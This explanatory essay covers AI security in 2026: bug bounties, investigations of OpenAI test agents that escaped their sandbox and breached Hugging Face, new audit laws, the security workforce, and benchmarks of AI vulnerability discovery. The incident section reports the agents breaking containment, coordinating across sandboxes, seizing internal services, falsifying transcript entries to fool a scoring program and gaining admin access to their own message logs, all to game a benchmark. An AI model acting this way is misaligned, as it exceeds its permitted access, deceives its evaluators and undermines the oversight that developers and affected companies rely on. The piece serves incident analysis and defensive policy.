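Vendors and researchers don't agree on which model behaviours deserve a report. A precise public claim helps, because the finder can then show that it is wrong. If a developer claims that its model fails on fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts, one bad answer is not a flaw, but 12 bad answers to 300 randomly chosen prompts are strong evidence against the claim. A useful report therefore gives the model's version or the date, the exact input and settings, the number of attempts and the number of failures. Some model flaws have no patch, so the finder may also have to decide how much to publish while the problem remains.

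Bug bounties pay outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities. Hugging Face runs one for its platform. Apple offers up to $1 million to anyone who can run arbitrary code with full privileges on Private Cloud Compute, and up to $250,000 for reaching users' request data from outside the trust boundary. An unclaimed reward is some evidence that the attack is difficult, but a spy agency that had found a way in would keep it secret rather than claim the reward.

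Bounties for model behaviour work best when the organiser can define success in advance, as Anthropic did with its fixed set of questions. A general offer to pay for harmful answers would bring in many reports with no clear way to rank them.

### Investigating the breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment, attacked outside systems and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models can exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Both companies and a small outside team later tried to establish what had happened.

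Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) credits a system in which a language model sorts security alerts, and says that correlating several alerts revealed the compromise. However, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an account of the company's later timeline by the consultancy noze, several tools had produced warnings, but nobody gave them high enough priority to connect them during the attack. Much of the attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day.

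*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the timeline's description of the evidence. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff recovered some of the agents' own logs from an outside machine the agents had used. They matched the commands in those logs with records from their own servers and reconstructed about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. Much of the material was encrypted, and some was misleading. The SANS Institute notes that responders had to work through agents' monologues and benchmark code that looked like real malware.

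The investigators used language models to read all this, but hosted models refused much of the work because it contained real attack commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies those models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run itself, which also kept the stolen credentials on its own machines. The analysis took hours, and Hugging Face says it would normally take days. On 16 July, the company could describe the attacker's actions in detail but did not know which model was responsible.

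OpenAI had the missing half of the evidence but didn't recognise it. Its technical report, published on 26 August, lists three alerts from the company's own monitoring. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They repaired it, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The third alert came on 19 July, after the attack had ended.

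The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier alerts as missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some could have led to an earlier response.

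A third account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two of whom work at METR, the evaluation organisation, and one at Redwood Research, which also studies AI risk. They had access to records that Hugging Face never saw, including the agents' written reasoning.

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
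|---|---|---|---|
| Main records | Its own server logs and some of the agents' logs | Internal logs and files the agents left behind | About 1,300 transcripts, and over 70,000 messages and files that agents sent one another |
| Who acted | One autonomous agent system, its model unknown at first | Many agents running two models, mainly an unreleased research model | About 700 agents, roughly 95% of them running the research model |
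| Purpose | Stealing the benchmark's solutions | Solving the benchmark's tasks | Mainly finding out how the scoring program worked |
| Extent | Five customer datasets, apparently linked to the benchmarks | Code run on 41 production workers, four private code repositories downloaded | Not one of its questions |

The accounts agree on the main point, that the agents attacked Hugging Face to do well on a test. The damage figures are also compatible, because Hugging Face's five datasets are customer content, while the four repositories contained the company's own code.

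The two accounts disagree about the agents' purpose. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted the solutions, which fits the datasets they opened. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the expected answers. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would also read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly, so they wanted to learn how it worked. This explanation is probably closer to the truth because it draws on the agents' reasoning and messages as well as their actions. However, a model's written reasoning isn't a perfect guide to why it acted, and the 700 agents may not all have had the same aim.

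The outside investigation also had limits, which Wijk and colleagues disclose. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but used about $400,000 in free API credits. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, although they say the text notes any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and could not confirm it. Fortune (2026) puts the outside report at 91 pages and OpenAI's at 37.

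Three people could not read all the material, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data and reporting nonexistent differences between datasets. The team noticed no deliberate lies, but weren't confident that they would have. Using a model from another developer would have removed that particular doubt.

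The records may not be complete. At least 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests of whether they could deceive the scoring program. By 19 July, agents also had administrator access to the system that stored their messages, and OpenAI copied those messages a day later. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had changed them, but can't rule it out. The evidence would have been much firmer if the test environment had sent a copy of every log entry to a machine the agents could not reach.

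To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that their collection covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 can support this only if nearly every search succeeded, since even 100 successes would put the lower limit at about 97%, by the same calculation as for the 300 trials.

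### The assumptions behind the test

Before the incident, OpenAI in effect claimed that a model under evaluation could not affect anything outside the test. Several assumptions behind this claim were false. Agents in separate sandboxes were supposed to be unable to communicate, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared internal service. The software around the sandboxes was supposed to withstand the models, but it had flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI also assumed that its staff would recognise a serious alert.

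A less obvious assumption was that the tasks were possible. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be exploited through the permitted flaw. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

The basic mistake was in the threat model. OpenAI ran the evaluation to find out whether its models could break into well-defended systems, but contained them with defences that worked only if the models couldn't do this. A test of a dangerous ability has to be safe even if the model has that ability.

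OpenAI has since removed the shared service from the environment, blocked outgoing connections by default while it rebuilt the controls, and required stronger isolation for every test. It also plans to have AI agents attack its defences continually, because a later change can undo a control that passed an earlier test. The flaws its agents had found went through ordinary disclosure. Willison (2026) notes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog, which makes the affected software, credits OpenAI with eight CVEs in the release notes for the repaired version.

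According to The Decoder, METR has asked AI companies to keep systematic records of agents' misbehaviour and to have independent researchers investigate the worst cases, or at least review the companies' own findings.

### What auditors can demand

Wijk and colleagues could investigate because OpenAI invited them, but from 2028 Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, follows California and New York in requiring these developers to be open about safety and report incidents, and adds the audit requirement.

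Latham & Watkins reports that the audit requirement applies to developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue, so a bad audit report may hurt its reputation more than its finances. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the law also has rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results.

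Law firms describe the audit differently. DLA Piper (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describe audits of AI models, while Levi and colleagues and Latham & Watkins describe an audit of compliance. The difference matters because the law has each developer write and publish its own framework for managing catastrophic risks. A compliance auditor could truthfully report that a developer had fully followed a weak framework. Cooley (2026) considers the requirement a shift from self-reporting to independent verification, which is fair as long as readers remember that the auditor is verifying compliance with the developer's own framework.

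In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, summarised by CIO Dive. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. MLex (2026) calls the two laws a first step towards later auditing requirements. Earlier versions of AB 1405 suggest how the registry might work. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* summarises a March 2026 draft that prohibited conflicts of interest and had a state agency handle reports of misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes minimum standards for audits carried out under state statutes, so the registry's effect will depend on how many statutes call for an audit.

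Some developers have voluntarily promised to give outside evaluators access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei called for third-party evaluators embedded in AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI. The value of these promises will depend on terms like those that limited Wijk and colleagues, such as who chooses the period under review and who can cut material from the report. With good terms, embedded evaluators could question decisions on the day they are made, which an annual audit cannot do. For example, they could have questioned the decision by OpenAI's staff on 27 June to let the test continue.

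## Who does this work, and how much of it can AI do?

Annual audits and embedded evaluation will need staff, as the rest of AI security already does. Most of these jobs are existing security jobs that also require some knowledge of AI.

| Kind of work | Typical task | Security background | AI knowledge to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure security | Protecting weights, training clusters and inference engines | Network and cloud security, access control | Where weights and cached prompts are stored, and how engines share work between users |
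| Product and model testing | Attacking an assistant and the software around it | Penetration testing, web security, reverse engineering | Prompt injection, and how to measure behaviour that varies between runs |
| Hardware and verification | Designing attestation, or checking what a data centre is computing | Chip security, cryptography, side channels | How training and inference use GPUs |
| Incident response | Containing a breach and reconstructing it | Forensics, log and malware analysis | How to read agents' transcripts, and how far to trust them |
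| Audit | Comparing a developer's claims with the evidence | Code review, compliance | What tests of a model can establish |
| Policy advice | Drafting rules that engineers can follow | Threat modelling, standards | What developers are able to measure and control |

The jobs overlap in practice. Someone testing an email assistant needs to understand its permissions as well as its model, which is part of the case for merging red teams. "Verification" here includes work for governments, such as checking that a country is keeping an agreement to limit the training of large models.

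### Is security experience the scarce part?

80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with a large social impact, recommends this work in its 2026 review *AI security*. It argues that most people will find it much easier to pick up the necessary AI knowledge than to build sufficient security skills, because the AI knowledge is mostly conceptual and can be self-taught, while learning to look at a system the way an attacker does takes years of practice. It also says that most leaders in AI safety have little hands-on security experience and so sometimes reinvent methods that security engineers already have. It considers the shortage of skilled people worst for specialists in infrastructure security, verification and hardware, and for people who combine deep security experience with a real understanding of machine learning.

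This seems right for much of the table, since an analyst can find a missing login on a model server without knowing how models are trained. It is less convincing for work on the weights, where an analyst can do little without linear algebra and statistics.

Abbey Chaver, who works for the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), identifies five neglected problems in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*: keeping models secret and unaltered, controlling who may use them, verifying what computing power is used for, working safely with AI systems that nobody fully trusts, and dealing with models that run without permission. Chaver estimates that about 120 people have significantly advanced work on these problems with regard to existential risk. Many do so part-time, so the full-time equivalent is probably 40 to 60.

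Chaver reached the figure by listing organisations and guessing how many people at each had contributed to relevant projects. The ranges for the five problems add up to 88–150, and 120 is close to the midpoint. Chaver calls the investigation "relatively shallow" and says it probably missed independent and unpublished work.

The number is also a poor guide to the size of the AI security workforce, because it is an estimate of how many people work on a funder's priorities. It leaves out AI red teaming, which Chaver considers relatively well funded, and research that relies heavily on machine learning, such as interpretability. It might not include an engineer who spends all year fixing flaws in vLLM either.

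80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving both want more people to enter the field, and 80,000 Hours refers readers to Coefficient Giving for grants, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected sources. Neither supports its account of the shortage with hiring data, and neither cites a study in which people with security backgrounds and people with machine-learning backgrounds test the same AI system for the same amount of time. The literature review by Sinha and colleagues covered only the two groups' papers. The claim that security experience is the harder part is therefore an informed opinion.

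### What AI systems can find

The shortage may also change as AI systems do more of the work. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it at first gave only to selected companies and open-source developers because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a simple procedure for using it:

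1. The model ranks each file of a program from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw.
2. Separate copies of the model start on the most promising files, in an isolated container that holds the program and its source code.
3. Each copy reads the code, forms a suspicion, and runs the program to test it.
4. Another copy receives the resulting report and judges whether the flaw is real and important enough to matter.

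One of the flaws was in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. The table uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". An ordinary frame has only a few slices, but a file could contain a frame with 65,536, one of which would be numbered 65,535. The program would then treat a neighbouring area that doesn't exist as part of that slice, and write outside its memory. Limiting the number of slices would prevent this. The flaw had been exploitable in principle since 2010, and years of fuzzing had missed it, presumably because random changes to a video almost never produce so many slices. Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a working attack on it.

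Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview flaws that an earlier model had found in the Firefox browser. The earlier model had turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw in the evening and had a complete exploit by morning. These are Anthropic's claims about its own product, but other people have since fixed many of the flaws.

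The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which doesn't sell models, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network's research section in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Given only the objective, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in any earlier test.

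GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours, which may be a single fast run.) The network had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections. AISI still calls the result a floor, because more money, better software around the model or a human helper could improve it. That is fair as a statement about the models, but a mistake in a router's settings made the network easier than AISI intended by giving the models a better starting position.

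Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* describes the two OpenAI models as far more capable than Mythos Preview. There is little evidence for that comparison, because AISI had tested Mythos Preview in April on a different, weakly defended network and had not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy. The 80,000 Hours review still states that AI systems can't launch sophisticated attacks from start to finish without human help, which is hard to reconcile with the Zero Energy result or the breach of Hugging Face in July.

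### Programs without source code

The evidence on how much AI can do is more mixed for reverse engineers, who usually have no source code. NeuroDeX used a language model for one step of decompiling a neural network, but newer studies give the whole task to an agent.

Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, who all work at universities, made the most direct comparison with people in *Humans vs. Machines* (2026). They gave nine models two small programs that 48 people had analysed in an earlier study, and scored each analysis out of seven. The ten best people averaged 6.7 on the first program and 5.5 on the second. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 averaged 6.6 to 6.8 on the first and 6.0 to 6.2 on the second. These models took about 11 minutes per program, while the people took 75 minutes on the first and 47 on the second. None of the other six models matched the best people on both programs.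 Some weak models barely looked at the program and then wrote a full report with invented findings, which happened in 12 of the 17 runs that scored zero.

Two small programs are a narrow test. The strong models read large parts of the code once and rarely went back to it. Doria and colleagues checked how far this approach could scale on 4,000 real programs. Depending on the type of program, 1.9% to 39.1% had too much decompiled code to fit in even a million-token context window.

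Larger programs have been harder for AI models, at least under ordinary conditions. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi et al., 2026) tested models on 19 programs, averaging about 17,000 lines, that experts wrote from scratch so that no model could have seen them in training. GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 31.5% of the test cases and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 26.9%. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.2%, but it was tested inside a model developer, without safeguards or a spending limit, and had four attempts per case. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

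The measure counts a case as solved if any of the four attempts is right. A model that succeeded on 70% of independent attempts would also score 99.2% (1 − 0.3⁴), but a client who received one answer from it would get a wrong one 30% of the time. Spence and colleagues say that picking out the correct answer remains a challenge.

*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 88 public reverse-engineering puzzles. In one of the two collections, the models could sometimes give the secret answer from the puzzle's description alone, without the program, so avoiding familiar programs was a sensible precaution. On the hard puzzles, the models typically recovered a program's structure but then failed to understand what it did. Larger budgets helped in few of these cases.

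The newest study, *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), tested models on commercial software. Kim, Lee and colleagues gave seven models twelve components of Windows, one at a time, with a disassembler, a debugger and no hints. An OpenAI grant supported the work. The models submitted 334 reports. After removing invalid reports and repeats by the same model, the researchers counted 248 findings, 116 of them by GPT-6 Sol. Running the models cost about $26,000. Across these experiments and a second set on GPT-6 Sol, the models found 146 distinct flaws that still crashed a version of Windows released nine months later.

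The seven models together also found only 58 of at least 228 other or overlapping flaws that Microsoft had fixed in the same components during those nine months. They often missed flaws in code they had inspected. GLM 5.3, for example, inspected 113 of the 154 functions in which at least one model found a flaw, but reported flaws in only 13. If such a tool finds no flaws, that is therefore weak evidence that a program is safe.

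### When most alarms are false

When a tool reports a possible flaw, someone has to check whether it is real, and even a tool that sounds accurate can create a lot of this work. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 20 of them flawed. A tool catches 90% of the flawed functions and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. It produces 18 true reports and about 200 false ones (2% of 9,980), so only one report in 12 is real. An analyst who takes an hour to check each report will spend about 12 hours per real flaw.

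Flaws really are about this rare. The 154 functions that Kim and colleagues traced were 0.17% of the 90,705 total, although the true share must be higher because the models missed some.

An automatic check that accepts 95% of the true reports and 1% of the false ones would leave about 17 true reports and two false ones, so about nine in ten would be real. Checks this good exist for some flaws. In C programs, a tool called AddressSanitizer stops the program when it detects certain kinds of improper memory access, so a reported flaw either triggers it or doesn't. Carlini and colleagues write that Mozilla confirmed all 112 Firefox bugs they had found this way with an earlier model.

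Kim and colleagues' check works without source code. It reruns each submitted crash on fresh copies of Windows, and then a language model compares the crash with the report's explanation. People who reviewed the results of the main experiment overturned one of 277 acceptances. Of the 58 rejections, 45 needed no subtle judgement because the test program didn't build or the check couldn't verify a crash.

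Automated checks for memory errors work because everyone agrees that a program shouldn't write outside its memory. Many other flaws break no such general rule. The llama.cpp server that let one client load another's saved chat never crashed and did what its code specified. A tester can automate a check for that flaw too, but only after someone has decided that a chat belongs to the person who started it.

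If half of the 18 true reports are of this kind, a crash test confirms nine and leaves 209 reports, of which nine, or one in 23, describe real flaws. The analyst has to read all 209 or give up on those nine. No confirmation step can recover the two flaws that the tool never reported. The problem is worse for a model's own behaviour, because people disagree about what counts as a flaw.

### Repair and relevance

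A confirmed flaw still needs a repair, and somebody has to decide which flaws deserve one first. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what its models have found in open-source software. These are the figures for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
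| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of what they reviewed, far better than one in 12. But they had reviewed only a sixth of the candidates, and Anthropic says human review is the step that limits the pace. Anthropic sent maintainers 3,225 reports without that review, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them. If 5.8% of those are also false, maintainers have about 190 false reports to sort out.

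Only 12% of the reported flaws had a patch, partly because some reports were recent and patches take time. Maintainers are also overloaded, and by May some had asked Anthropic to slow down (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Organisations patch flaws faster when they own the code. Companies using an Anthropic tool on their own software patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with another model's help. British government departments found over 400 flaws in a series of AI hackathons and patched hundreds of them (Muncaster, *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*, 2026).

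Judging whether a bug matters is harder than judging whether it is real. The 94.2% includes real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the faulty code isn't normally reachable. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human experts gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 cases. The May figures cover 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed 90.6% of them as real but only 62.4% as high or critical. The May sample is larger and contains only findings with high ratings, where exaggeration shows up most, so it is probably the better guide for a team deciding what to fix immediately.

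Research on security agents has concentrated on finding vulnerabilities. Of the papers surveyed in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), 32% deal with detection, 3% with finding the root cause and 2% with triage (sorting bug reports by urgency).

### What is left for specialists

Human specialists may spend less time searching for flaws and more time deciding what to test, which rules a system must follow, and which findings matter to its owner. The queues behind Anthropic's figures are consistent with this, since flaws now take little effort to find but still take a lot to review. For instance, a flaw in llama.cpp's network component is urgent for a company that exposes the component to the internet but irrelevant to one that never turns it on, and a reviewer can't tell from the source code how a company uses it.

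The other expectation is that AI systems will take over these tasks as well, and they have already begun to. Anthropic gives some security teams a tool that builds a threat model from a program's code and uses it to direct the search. In a test on 30 public Windows flaws, Kim and colleagues' automatic judge matched the vendor's label for the type of harm in 95% of its answers. Carlini and colleagues warn that the number of findings may eventually force them to relax human review. An agent with access to a company's network settings could check whether the llama.cpp component is switched on.

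The first expectation describes 2026 well, but today's queues are weak evidence that it will last. One OpenAI model never solved AISI's hardest test, but its successors solved it every time, and relevance often depends on facts that an agent could look up. Some decisions will stay with people for reasons other than skill. A company's owners have to choose which losses they will accept, and a customer may reasonably refuse an audit in which a developer's model checked that developer's work.

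Even if the work shifts permanently towards judgement, training enough people to do it would be a problem. If 80,000 Hours is right that people learn to think like attackers through practice, they have mostly learned by searching for flaws, which agents now do for a few hundred dollars. Employers who want experienced reviewers in ten years may have to keep paying beginners to find flaws that a model could find faster.
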